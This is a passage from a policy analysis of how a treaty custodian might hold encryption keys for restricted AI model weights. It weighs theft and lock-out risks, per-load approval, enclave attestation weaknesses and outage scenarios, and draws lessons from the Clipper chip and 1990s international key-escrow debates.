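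|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 0.05 | 0.000003 |
| 5 of 9 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.00006 | 0.008 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.000003 | 0.05 |
| 9 of 9 | 0.000000001 | 0.6 |

Under the six-of-nine scheme, the states are about 130 times as likely to be locked out as to have the key stolen. That may be the right choice for a dangerous model, since a lock-out can end when a holder comes back but a theft cannot be undone. It would be a poor choice for a model that hospitals or power grids depended on. The weighted scheme with an American veto would reduce the chance of theft slightly, to 0.00004, but raise the chance of a lock-out to 0.10, because the absence of the United States alone would cause one.

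If the holders refreshed their shares every three months, and each refresh also removed any intruders, a thief would have to steal six shares within the same quarter. This would lower the yearly chance of a successful theft from about one in 16,000 to about one in ten million.

All of these figures assume that the founders' shares are stolen or withheld independently, which is hard to arrange among states. Forethought chose the Five Eyes countries partly because they already share sensitive information, and such close allies might well be compromised together or refuse together. If the five always did so, with the same 0.1 chance, and the other four founders remained independent, the chance of theft would rise from 0.00006 to 0.03, because a thief who got into the alliance would need only one more share. The chance of a lock-out would rise from 0.008 to 0.10, because only four holders would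 remain without the alliance. Although the quorum would still be six of nine, a United States that could count on its four closest allies would have to persuade only one other founder.

Shared equipment has a similar effect. Brandão and colleagues warn that if all the holders run the same operating system, one flaw in it may let an attacker into every system with almost no extra effort. Even a 0.01 chance of such a flaw would be more than a hundred times the 0.00006 chance of six separate break-ins. The researchers recommend using a mix of, for example, hardware, software suppliers and locations, although it is difficult to predict before an attack which differences will matter. Nine states could buy their key-storage devices from different manufacturers and write their own software for the same procedure, but they would have less choice about the AI chips that receive the key. If every approved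 data centre used one company's enclaves, a flaw in that design could expose the weights of any model running there, and a larger quorum would not prevent it.

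## Should the custodian keep a spare key or approve every use?

A lock-out does more harm the more often a model's users need the custodian. Users who need it once in ten years may not notice a week's absence, but those who need it for every question they put to the model can do no work if it is absent for even a minute. Earlier key systems included both extremes. *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* (Denning, 1997) describes AT&T's Crypto Backup, in which an agent recovered the key to a file on request and otherwise took no part. In Bell Atlantic's Yaksha, a central server created a key for every conversation and sent it to both parties.

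A treaty could put its custodian at either extreme or somewhere between. The response times below are rough guesses at what users would tolerate.

| What needs the custodian | What the custodian can prevent | What it learns about users' work | How fast it must answer | What an outage stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery in a defined emergency | Nothing in ordinary use | Nothing | Days or weeks | Only recoveries |
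| Each transfer of the weights to another organisation or country | Spread to new holders | Who will receive the model | Days | New transfers |
| Each deployment of a version at a site | Unapproved versions and sites | Which version runs where | Hours or days | New sites and updates |
| Each load of the weights into a machine's memory | New and restarted copies | How many copies start, where and when | Seconds or minutes, at any hour | Restarts and any growth in use |
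| Each job | Any further work | The timing and amount of all work, and its content if the custodian inspects it | A fraction of a second | Everything |

### What a spare key is good for

Recovery-only custody does not limit anyone who already has a working key. If a laboratory gives the custodian a wrapped copy of its data key and keeps another copy for its own machines, it can run the model whenever it likes, or pass it to an army, without the custodian knowing. This design does not help a treaty meant to restrict use unless something else, such as chips that follow agreed rules, enforces the restriction.

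The spare could still help with inspection. An inspectorate with the right to open the deposit could test the model whenever it chose, without asking the laboratory for a copy. The laboratory might have deposited a less dangerous model than the one it uses, so the inspectors would need to compare the two. Scher and Thiergart suggest running evaluations in an enclave and checking that the code and weights are the same as in deployment. If the custodian recorded a fingerprint of the weights when they were deposited, the parties would also have proof of what the laboratory stored. That could settle a later dispute about whether a state had declared a particular model, although it could not show that the state had no others.

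A dishonest developer might deposit a key that opens nothing, and the custodian might not find out until an emergency. Denning's catalogue includes a remedy contributed by the cryptographer Eric Verheul. The sender encrypts the same key twice, once for the recipient and once for a recovery agent, and attaches a short piece of data that lets anyone check that the two copies match without learning the key. A developer could do this with its own machines as the recipient and the custodian as the recovery agent, and the check would show that the custodian's key opens the model if the machines' key does.

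A spare key might matter most when a company fails or a state breaks up. The people who controlled the working key may disappear, and a model that hospitals rely on could become unreadable. A custodian could pass the spare to a successor, provided the treaty had defined who counts as one before rival claimants appeared.

Since nobody needs the spare in a hurry, the custodian can keep it offline. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected until a machine has to decrypt the weights. This is easy with a key used once a decade and manageable with a few deployments a month, but hardly possible if machines load the model at all hours. Per-use authorization gives the custodian more control, but it also exposes the key to more attacks.

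Denning also describes time-delayed escrow, a scheme by the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser. The trustees hold pieces of a puzzle instead of the key, and must combine them before they can start the long computation that solves it. The delay was meant to protect against a government that abandoned the rules and tried to recover a large share of its citizens' keys at once. It would probably be less useful for a treaty, because a custodian would hold only a few very valuable keys, and a state with large data centres would have enough computing power to solve one puzzle.

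### Approving each load in practice

Cloud companies already run automated checks much like per-load approval. Microsoft says a confidential virtual machine (a rented machine inside an enclave) in its cloud must pass attestation at startup before it can obtain its keys. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* states that the key-release feature accepts evidence only from Microsoft's own attestation service. If nine states copied this arrangement, they could divide the master key among themselves and still be unable to use it whenever one company's attestation service was down or had orders to refuse. That is another reason for each state to check attestations itself.

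Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers keep a master key outside its cloud and approve or refuse each request to use it. This gives the customer independent control and a separate audit trail, but AWS's *External key stores* warns that for most customers the added risk of delays and outages will outweigh the perceived security benefit. AWS commits to 99.999% availability for its standard key service, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, but makes no such commitment for keys held outside its cloud.

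AWS also encrypts the data with its own key before the outside key holder adds a second layer, so neither can decrypt it alone. A state could protect its model in the same way. The custodian could then block use of the model but could not run it, even with a copy of the file. This would reassure a state that feared theft by the custodian, but neither an inspectorate nor a successor after a collapse could open the model without that state's help.

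Distance matters if the custodian has to approve every job. AWS advises customers to choose a location where a signal can reach the outside key and return within 35 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the key can be at most 3,500 kilometres away. Geneva is over 6,000 kilometres from New York and about 8,000 from Beijing. A custodian that approved jobs at this speed would need equipment on several continents, with a host state for each site. One site might be enough if the custodian approved each loading of a model instead of each job, because a large model can take minutes to load and an extra second makes little difference.

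Whether people can approve each use also depends on the number of requests. *Cloud key management*, documentation from the key-storage equipment maker Futurex, gives AWS's targets for an outside key holder as 1,800 requests per second, each answered within 250 milliseconds. At that rate the custodian would receive over 155 million requests a day and decide all of them automatically. Cryptographers warned in 1998 that demands for fast access remove safeguards. Models are loaded much less often. If a thousand copies of a model each restarted every ten days, the custodian would receive a hundred requests a day, or about one every 14 minutes, and a small staff could review each.

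The staff would also have to keep the list of approved software up to date. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker may start an old enclave program with a known flaw if the key service still accepts it. The custodian therefore has to remove a flawed version from the list quickly, but a hospital that has not yet installed the new version will not be able to restart its model.

### What approval cannot control

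Because attestation covers only software and hardware, the custodian cannot tell what a user intends. If a ministry loads an approved general-purpose model at an approved site, the request looks the same whether the ministry wants to schedule surgeries or plan a military operation.

The custodian could ask to see the jobs, but *Beyond Training* points out that monitoring every query intrudes on privacy more than monitoring training runs does. Governments would also object because they want to keep their work secret. Even if the custodian didn't see the jobs, the other parties could infer from a sudden rise in loads at a defence ministry that something was about to happen.

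Scher and Thiergart describe a less intrusive option, in which small classifier programs run beside the model and check its work on the spot. Inspectors would learn whether the deployment followed the rules but would see little of the work itself. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that the method would take one or two years to develop. They expected difficulty verifying that the classifiers were running properly in a country that wanted to cheat.

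The custodian's control also weakens once the model is running. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* describes a virtual machine with an encrypted disk. The machine's hardware keeps the data key while the disk is attached, so disabling the master key has no immediate effect. The disk stays usable until someone detaches it, and then it can't be reattached. A treaty-restricted model could likewise keep running for weeks after the custodian withdrew approval, if nobody restarted the machine.

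Designers can instead make a running program depend on continued access to the key. Camunda, which sells software for managing business processes, explains in *Key state behavior* that one of its services freezes while running if the customer disables the key. An enclave program for an AI model could check in with the custodian every few minutes and erase the weights if it got no answer. The custodian could then stop a running model, but a fault in the custodian's network could also stop it.

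*Beyond Training* found that two of the three AI companies it examined most closely already offered a way to suspend a running deployment. But none of the twenty mechanisms it assessed, including suspension, was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### How far the custodian can trust an enclave

Per-load approval also depends on the enclaves that receive the key. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the enclaves in AMD's server processors, explains that attestation proves which code a machine has loaded but not that the code is correct. The design also assumes that whoever physically hosts the machine won't attack the hardware. That assumption may be reasonable when the host is a cloud company that could lose customers, but not when the host is the state that the treaty restricts.

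In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack on current Intel and AMD enclaves that requires physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also broke the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips, which depends on those enclaves. Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it does not promise its enclaves will resist physical attacks of this type, and AMD took the same position. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes another attack on both companies' enclaves, from September 2026, that requires control of the server and a device attached to its memory.

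In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) described attacks that expose data on AMD's confidential machines. One of them also allows forged attestation reports, which is especially serious because a custodian who trusts a forged report might send the key to a machine that does not protect it at all.

Attestation is also weak evidence of where a machine is. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden studied a common method of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that a client could check a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. A treaty that approved particular sites would need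 other evidence of location, such as visits by inspectors.

Researchers disagree about how NVIDIA's chips protect the weights in memory. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights are unencrypted there because encryption would slow every access, and the hardware instead controls which programs may read them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as encrypted the whole time. The parties' engineers would have to determine which description is correct before relying on the chips.

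Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that turning on the protection reduced output on an older H100 chip by 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another. On the newer Blackwell chips, changes to software and settings removed most of the slowdown.

Enclaves seem useful against thieves who reach a machine only over a network, but a custodian should not rely on them alone against a state that owns the building. The custodian would also need inspectors, seals and cameras around the machines, and per-load approval would be only about as strong as that supervision, at least until chips can withstand physical attacks.

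### A two-day outage in three countries

Suppose a treaty-restricted model reads scans and suggests treatments for hospitals in three countries. Each country has enough machines for 100 copies, and faults and updates restart each running copy at random about once every ten days. At midnight on Sunday the custodian goes offline for 48 hours. Country A runs all its copies day and night. Country B shuts down 60 of them every evening to save electricity and loads them again in the morning. Country C runs all its copies but has a brief power cut at noon on Monday.

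Under recovery-only custody, the outage does not affect the hospitals, because Country C reloads the model with its own key after the power cut. The outage would matter only to a country that lost its working key during the same two days. But the custodian could not stop any of the three countries from using the model for weapons research at any time.

Under per-load approval, each copy stops for the rest of the outage if it restarts. The chance that a given copy gets through two days without restarting is about 82%, so the countries fare very differently:

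| | Copies running when the outage starts | Copies running when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 82 |
| Country B | 40 | 33 |
| Country C | 100 | 0 |

If the custodian had to approve every job, all three countries would lose the model at midnight.

The hospitals would still have to wait after the custodian came back online, because 185 copies would need approval. An automated system could approve them quickly, but if an officer spent ten minutes on each, the last copy would start 31 hours later, more than three days after the outage began.

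Operators would also learn to avoid restarts. Country B would probably stop shutting down copies at night, and all three would put off updates that required a restart. An unreliable custodian thus encourages operators to load the model as rarely as possible, which gives the custodian fewer chances to exercise control, since it can do so only when a copy is being loaded.

Governments would press for a rule that lets machines go ahead if the custodian doesn't answer. Engineers call this failing open, and Google chose it after an outage in June 2025. A faulty automatic update had spread through the system that checks requests to Google's cloud services. According to ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis*, the system then could not authorize any request to any service. Google said in its first statement, preserved in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, that the incident lasted three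 hours and that engineers had restored service by bypassing the check. In a later report, reposted by its customer Ventrata, Google promised to redesign the system so that requests would still go through if a check failed.

Failing open makes sense for a check on customers' quotas, but under a treaty it would let a state get unrestricted use of the model by causing an outage. If the custodian in the example failed open, anyone with the encrypted file could load as many copies as their machines allowed during the two-day outage. Those copies would keep running after the custodian came back online, because they would already have the key.

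### Leases, standing approvals and emergency permits

A lease would let users continue for a limited time without the custodian. AWS suggests keys that expire very quickly as an alternative to an outside key holder, with perhaps similar control and less risk of outages. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* applies the same idea to chips, with operating licences that an authority could deliver on physical media to machines with no network connection. The authority would normally renew the licences automatically but could refuse if, for example, someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a firmware version could be ready within a year, but they rate its tamper resistance as low and warn of forged licences.

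A longer lease lets the hospitals keep using the model through a longer outage, but it also lets a violator continue for longer. If a lease lasts *L* days and machines renew it every *r* days, an outage that begins just before a renewal leaves them only *L* − *r* days of use. A state that has lost its permission can continue for up to *L* days. With daily renewals, the hospitals need three-day leases to get through a two-day outage, and a violation could then last up to three days. The parties could vary the lease by site, with perhaps a month for hospitals and an hour for a laboratory that could do harm quickly. They would have to decide who may grant an extension, as with expiring rule sets for chips.

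A lease would help Country C only if it also covered restarts. The enclave would have to store the data key through the power cut, erase it when the lease ended, and use a clock that the operator could not turn back. The attack published in September 2026 lets someone who controls a server feed old data to an enclave, so engineers could not assume that the enclave would meet these requirements.

The custodian could also approve a class of uses in advance, such as up to 100 copies of one program at each of three named data centres. Machines that matched the description would load the model automatically, and staff would handle only exceptions. If the approved program were narrow enough, this would also ease the problem of judging users' intentions. For example, a program that accepts only scans and returns only a diagnosis would be hard to use for planning a war. Unless flaws in the program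 let users get around these limits, the custodian could infer a good deal about the use from the program's fingerprint.

For outages longer than the lease, each health ministry could hold a sealed emergency permit, valid for perhaps 100 loads over three days and only for the hospital program. Opening it would create a signed record, and the custodian would review the reasons afterwards. Country C could then restart its model as soon as the power returned. This review deters a government that will want another permit, but not one that needs the model only once. If three days with a model would be enough to design a biological weapon, the custodian should approve every load and refuse by default, and hospitals should not depend on that model.

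## What did the Clipper chip show about third parties holding keys?

The United States tried a form of recovery-only custody for telephone calls. In April 1993 the government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls strongly enough to defeat ordinary eavesdroppers. Two federal agencies would each hold part of every chip's key and release it to investigators with legal authority to listen. The agencies would play no role in ordinary calls.

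According to Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), the plan began after AT&T announced a device in 1992 that would encrypt calls on ordinary telephones. The US government worried that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T agreed to switch to it, and the government agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each.

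### How the agencies held the keys

Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, had 80-bit keys. The federal standard of the time, DES, had 56-bit keys, so trying every key would take about 17 million times as many attempts against Skipjack. The NSA kept the design secret. Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid explain in *Key Escrowing Today* that otherwise anyone could have built products with the same strong cipher and no access for investigators. Smid managed the scheme at NIST, and Denning reviewed the classified design as an outside expert.

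Each chip contained a permanent unit key that could unlock the keys that encrypted calls. A workstation in a secure facility generated the unit key, programmed it into the chip and split it into two components. The two escrow agencies were NIST and a computing division of the Treasury, and officers from both had to be present. Each agency took away one component, encrypted on a floppy disk, and kept it in a safe.

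The split used an operation called exclusive-or, which compares two strings of bits place by place and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Suppose the unit key is 1011. The workstation picks a random component, say 0110, and combines it with the key by exclusive-or to get the other component, 1101. Combining the two components the same way gives 1011 again. As with a single share in Shamir's scheme, one component alone reveals nothing about the key. The real key and its components were each 80 bits long.

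Clipper's key escrow was a two-of-two quorum, so losing either component made the key unrecoverable. The cryptographer Silvio Micali raised this problem at a meeting with industry in June 1994, according to the *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption* (Oldehoeft, 1994). He preferred schemes in which, for example, any three of five trustees could recover the key.

When two people made an encrypted call, their devices agreed on a new session key. Each chip then sent a 128-bit "Law Enforcement Access Field" with three parts:

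- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the session key, encrypted with the unit key (80 bits)
- a checksum (16 bits), a number calculated from the session key and other data so that the receiving chip could detect tampering

The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all compatible chips shared. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a field with a correct checksum.

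An investigation would then go like this:

1. Investigators record the call and the access field. A special processor decrypts the field with the family key and reads the serial number.
2. They send the serial number to both agencies, with a certificate of their legal authority. A government attorney confirms that the wiretap is authorized.
3. Officers from the two agencies bring their components to the investigators and load them into the processor, which combines them into the unit key.
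4. The processor decrypts the session key, and with it the call.
5. When the authorization ends, the investigators erase the unit key, and each agency receives a confirmation.

The procedure divided the work as well as the key. Escrow officers watched the programming of the chips but could not do it themselves, and they had neither the family key nor a processor that could decrypt calls. But the whole unit key existed at two points, in the programming workstation and in the investigators' processor. Until the investigators erased their copy, they could use it to decrypt any other call from the same device. Both escrow agencies also belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, so a determined president might have been able to direct all three, whereas two states in a treaty would at least have different governments.

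### Blaze's experiment

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way to bypass the scheme in 1994 without breaking the cipher or learning any part of a unit key. The NSA had lent him a prototype computer card with a related chip, Capstone, and agreed that the results could be published. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) examined how the chip forced users to send a genuine access field.

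Blaze sent the card altered fields through its normal interface. The card rejected any field with even one wrong bit, as well as old fields from earlier session keys. But a receiving chip does not have the sender's unit key or serial number, so it can't directly check the parts of the field that depend on them and relies on the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass by chance.

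A sender could test random fields on their own card until one passed. At 38 milliseconds per attempt, this took about 42 minutes on average, and Blaze calculated that 60 cards running in parallel would take less than 45 seconds. The receiving chip would accept the field and decrypt the message as usual. Investigators who opened the field would find a correct checksum, but the serial number and session key would be meaningless. Blaze built a file-encryption program that worked this way.

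The government replied that little had changed. NIST stressed in its June 1994 *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the method did not weaken users' privacy. It said the designers had "recognized and accepted" that someone willing to make enough effort could disable the access feature, but NIST thought such a person would more likely just use a different encryption device. Denning and Smid added that AT&T's telephone device timed out if it did not quickly receive a valid field, and that future cards could lock after receiving too many invalid fields.

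Blaze agreed that 42 minutes was too slow for telephone calls, though not for e-mail or stored files. Locking the card would let an attacker disable someone else's card by adding noise to the connection. A longer checksum would be a better defence. At the same speed, one card would need about five years to match a 32-bit checksum, although 60 cards would need only a month. A 64-bit checksum would make the search infeasible, but it would not fit in the existing field, and enlarging the field would probably have required redesigning many components.

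The division of the key thus held up, while the mechanism meant to make the key useful to investigators failed. However, the division had barely been tested. The agencies held keys for 17,000 chips by March 1994, but had not yet released any working components when Denning and Smid wrote that September.

Blaze traced the weakness to the unusual requirement that the chips guarantee access for a third party who took no part in the exchange. A treaty custodian with a spare key would be in much the same position, since the developer could deposit a useless key or later re-encrypt the model under another one. A custodian would be better placed if the operator could not load the model without its approval each time.

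Even that custodian would depend on evidence from a machine held by someone with a motive to cheat. The signature on an attestation is far harder to guess than a 16-bit checksum, but the attack on AMD's confidential machines reported in November 2026 still lets an attacker forge attestation reports. The parties to a treaty would do well to give sceptical outsiders the real hardware to test, as the NSA did, but preferably before they adopt a standard.

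### Why the scheme died

Blaze's result made the front page of the *New York Times*, but it probably did not end the policy, which the government was still pursuing in 1997. Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people in early 2021 for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, including former officials, industry figures and privacy advocates, and none named the flaw as the decisive cause. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed anyway, because a growing database of keys would have attracted thieves and the scheme required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. At the 1994 workshop, the estimated price was $15 for a Clipper chip and $90 for a Capstone, in lots of 10,000. Only AT&T ever produced a full product based on the system.

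People who wanted encryption without escrow could already get it in free software. The best-known program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), spread around the world over the internet. But several of the people Jarvis and Martin interviewed remembered it as too difficult for most users, and Denning said PGP had no effect on the policy. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, recalled that the agency worried much more about encryption in large companies' products.

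The interviewees disagreed about how much the courts contributed to the policy's end. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that the First Amendment protected the source code of encryption software as speech. This threatened the export controls that gave the government most of its influence over manufacturers. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thought the court rulings were the main reason the policy ended. But Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, said that the policy papers for senior officials and the president never treated the cases as significant.

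Pressure from Congress may also explain why the White House retreated. Pednekar-Magal and Shields argued in 2003 that it did so because it knew Congress would otherwise end the scheme by passing a bill to free encryption from controls. Jarvis and Martin give this explanation less weight because Congress was deadlocked and passed neither that bill nor its rivals, and because their interviewees did not stress it.

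Jarvis and Martin conclude that industry's opposition was decisive. Microsoft and other companies argued that foreign customers would turn to foreign suppliers rather than buy products to which the US government had a key. A 1993 industry survey had counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. The companies' argument became harder to answer in 1997, when other governments declined to support escrow, although according to Baker nobody had looked closely at whether the argument was true.

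This explanation seems the most likely, but the evidence has limits. Eleven people were recalling events more than twenty years old, some of them had reputations to protect, and former officials may not have been free to discuss everything. George, for one, did not think industry had much influence. The causes also reinforced each other. The companies could point to foreign competition because strong ciphers were available abroad, and Baker thought privacy groups succeeded because industry was on their side.

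The scheme also could not directly compel anyone to use it. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) made its use voluntary, even for federal agencies. Criminals could choose other products, and companies could decline to build the chip into theirs. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Jarvis and Martin that escrow could not work unless companies wanted it to. A treaty could make custody compulsory, but governments would still need AI developers to cooperate, and developers might also fear losing foreign customers.

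Clint Brooks, the NSA official who developed the idea of key escrow, saw the failure differently. Kalat (2019), in the consultancy BRG's history column *Nervous System*, writes that Brooks hoped to win over privacy advocates with a stronger cipher than any on the market and a key divided between two agencies. In a 2020 memoir, Brooks wrote of having naively hoped that the internet would foster "a national deliberation" on the subject, and accused opponents of "deliberate misinformation and disinformation".

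In *NSA's Clint Brooks retrospective on key escrow*, John Gilmore (2025) quotes these passages and rejects the charge. He had opposed the scheme, and he argues that its opponents raised real problems that the NSA never answered. US agencies had misused wiretaps before, for instance against critics of the Vietnam War, and the NSA could not explain why other governments would not demand the same access.

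Brooks was right that the public debate was too short, but the government was largely responsible. According to BRG's *Nervous System*, AT&T's production schedule set the timetable. When NIST asked for comments on the proposed standard, it had not named the escrow agencies. According to NIST (1994), 213 individuals, 19 industry organizations and 7 federal organizations complained that it had not announced the details of the escrow system.

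The standard remained in place for more than fifteen years after the policy ended. The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, and NIST withdrew the standard on 19 October 2015, along with five others that it considered obsolete. NIST's *Announcing the Withdrawal of Six (6) Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (2015) records comments from a single industry organization, which supported the decision and mentioned the possible misuse of escrowed keys. In *The US government bids adieu to Clipper Chip* (2015), Bohannon, then an executive at the software company Red Hat, blames Clipper's failure on secrecy and the lack of outside advice. He contrasts Clipper with NIST's later open international competition to replace DES, which even one of the losers praised.

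### Why cryptographers opposed government key recovery

After Clipper, the US government promoted "key recovery", in which private companies could hold the spare keys instead of federal agencies. Eleven cryptographers and security experts, among them Blaze and Gilmore, examined such proposals in a 1997 report, which they updated the next year. They considered only whether anyone could build the system securely and at what cost, not whether wiretaps were desirable. An industry-funded group coordinated the 1997 edition. By mid-1998, the experts knew of no substantive published reply to their technical concerns.

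In the updated edition, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998), in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption*, identify three demands that made government access much riskier than an ordinary company's backup of its own keys:

- **Covert access.** The owner of a key must not find out that someone has recovered it. This removes the person most likely to notice a mistake or a fraud.
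- **Universal use.** Every encryption product must include recovery, whether or not its users benefit from it.
- **Fast access.** The recovery agent must produce a key within two hours, at any time of day or night. If a request looks doubtful, there may be no time to check it.

Any such system creates a new path to the unencrypted data that the owner doesn't control. Staff may abuse it out of greed or ideology, or because someone is blackmailing them. In an international system, a national police force might use its access to help its own country's companies. The recovery agent's database also holds many valuable keys, so attackers can justify spending much more to break into it than into any one user's computer.

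Splitting the keys reduces this danger but does not remove it. Abelson and colleagues point out that splitting them at least doubles the agents' costs, and that both the system for assembling the parts and the assembled key become new targets. A thief could instead steal a police officer's signature key and use it to forge requests for the keys.

Keeping keys also removes the protection called forward secrecy. With forward secrecy, two telephones erase their session key after a call, so nobody can steal it later and decrypt a recording. Key recovery requires a recovery agent to keep the means of decryption for years, and in that time the agent might become careless, go bankrupt or be bought by a competitor.

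Much of Abelson and colleagues' argument concerns scale. They expected a universal system to involve thousands of products and recovery agents, about 100 million internet users and hundreds of billions of session keys. More than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone might request keys. Nobody had run a secure system of that size.

Abelson and colleagues wrote that it is "not difficult" to build small systems that recover keys under an agreed policy, and that many organizations already had ways to keep their data available. At the 1994 workshop, the security company Fischer International said it had been escrowing keys in software for a decade because customers were afraid of losing them. Abelson and colleagues found that the commercial demand for key recovery was for stored data, because a caller who loses a session key can start again with a new one. Model weights are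 stored data, so a laboratory could have its own reasons to want a spare key.

### Which lessons apply to AI models

A treaty would avoid some of the problems that key escrow had in the 1990s and make others worse. The treaty entries below are inferences, since no such treaty exists.

| | Key recovery as the US government wanted it | Treaty custody of model keys |
|---|---|---|
| Number of keys | Up to hundreds of billions of session keys | Perhaps dozens, one or a few for each restricted model |
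| Who may request one | Tens of thousands of police agencies worldwide | Approved data centres, inspectors and the treaty's parties |
| Whether the owner knows | No | Yes, if every release goes into a log that all parties can read |
| Time to respond | Two hours | Days for a spare key; seconds or minutes for approval of each load |
| What one stolen key exposes | One device's calls or one organization's files, or far more if it is a recovery agent's own key | The whole model, if the thief also has the encrypted file |

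The small scale helps with staffing and checking. Officers who handle one or two requests a year can meet the applicant in person, take a week to verify the request and tell every party before they act. But if the custodian had to approve every load, the demand for fast access at all hours would return.

A treaty system with few keys could be more dangerous than a domestic system with millions, because each key might attract a more determined thief. Suppose, for illustration, that a domestic recovery agent holds 100 million keys and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of being stolen in a given year. Thieves would steal about 100 keys a year, each exposing one user. A treaty custodian with 50 keys and the same odds would lose about one every 20,000 years. But a foreign intelligence service might spend heavily to steal the key to a powerful model. If that raised the yearly chance to one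 in a hundred for each key, the custodian would lose a key about every two years.

The damage would also last longer. A stolen unit key exposed the calls from one chip, and its owner could buy another device. Someone who decrypts a model's weights can copy them without limit, and changing the key afterwards does not help. Nothing equivalent to forward secrecy is available either, because the key has to last as long as the model is in use. A thief could copy the encrypted file today and wait years for a chance to steal the key.

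The treaty's main advantage over key recovery is that keys can be released openly. Clipper's designers had to hide releases from the people under investigation. Treaty parties could require that all of them be notified before a release is valid, which would give several suspicious governments a chance to catch a forged request. They would lose some of this protection if a state demanded secrecy for its military uses, or if inspectors wanted to test a model without warning its developer.

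The warning about insiders applies fully to a small custodian, which has fewer people to corrupt but also fewer colleagues who might notice the corruption. Threshold decryption partly addresses the warning about assembled keys because it lets several holders use a master key without assembling it. However, the machine that runs the model still needs the data key.

Blaze reports that in 2010, years after Clipper, US investigators carried out 3,194 wiretaps, encountered encryption in six and obtained the evidence in all six. They did not need escrowed keys because the unencrypted data, or a key to it, was usually on some computer they could reach. A spy who wants a restricted model might likewise ignore the custodian and attack a data centre where the decrypted weights are in memory.

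Of Clipper's problems, competition from unrestricted alternatives may be the hardest for a custody scheme to avoid. Buyers in the 1990s could choose among dozens of ciphers that did not come with a government key. A state under a treaty could not easily replace a particular model, but it could download a public one such as Kimi K3 or train its own. Custody would therefore restrict a state only while the locked model was clearly better than any it could get without permission, or while the treaty also limited training and publication.

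## Why did attempts to make key escrow international fail?

Clipper's two escrow agencies both belonged to the US government, which made the scheme a poor fit for international calls. The US and German governments might each want to decrypt a call between Chicago and Frankfurt, and neither would want the other to do so secretly. *Europeans Reject U.S. Plan On Electronic Cryptography* (Andrews, 1997) reported that US officials had long accepted that escrow needed other countries to join, because people could otherwise route their messages through countries without it. From 1995 to 1997, US officials tried to build a common system. Most governments declined, and the two main supporters, France and the United Kingdom, had dropped their own schemes by 2000.

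### Whose agents hold the keys?

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by outside advisers to the US government, took up this question in an appendix, *The International Scope of Cryptography Policy*. It predicted that foreign governments would resist any system whose keys were "escrowed solely in the United States", and compared three arrangements:

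| Who could obtain the keys | Difficulty for other governments | Difficulty for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| US agents, for all products that Americans use or US companies sell, anywhere in the world | Loss of sovereignty | Spies would have to obtain keys one at a time, which is too slow for bulk interception |
| Each country's agents, for that country's own people | Little, since every country has the same powers | Spies would have to ask a foreign agent, and so reveal their targets |
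| Both the United States and the country where someone uses the product | Loss of sovereignty | The same slowness as in the first arrangement |

The council found it hard to imagine a close ally announcing that its citizens and industries were open to US spying. Senior US officials had testified in late 1994 that the first arrangement was probably feasible, but a year later they seemed to have backed away from it.

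The second arrangement could work for the police, who already had agreements for exchanging evidence across borders. But those agreements could be too slow for urgent cases, and some of the governments that had signed them were untrustworthy on certain subjects. The council also asked, but did not answer, how a foreign user could be sure that the United States had not kept a copy of any key it generated.

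### A key that two countries can recover

Nigel Jefferies, Chris Mitchell and Michael Walker of Royal Holloway proposed a technical solution in *A Proposed Architecture for Trusted Third Party Services* (1995). Each user would register with a trusted third party, an organisation in their own country that supplies keys and can recover them for the police. When users in two different countries communicated, either country's third party could recover the key without asking the other.

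Suppose Alice in France writes to Bob in Britain. The numbers here are tiny, and all the arithmetic is modulo 23:

1. The French and British third parties agree on a secret that only they know, and on a public base number, 5.
2. Each puts the secret and Bob's name through the same formula and gets Bob's private receiving key, say 7. The British third party gives this key to Bob. The French one works out the matching public value, 5⁷ = 17, and gives that to Alice.
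3. Alice has a private sending key, 3, whose public value is 5³ = 10. She computes 17³ = 14, encrypts her message with 14 as the key, and sends the public value 10 along with it.
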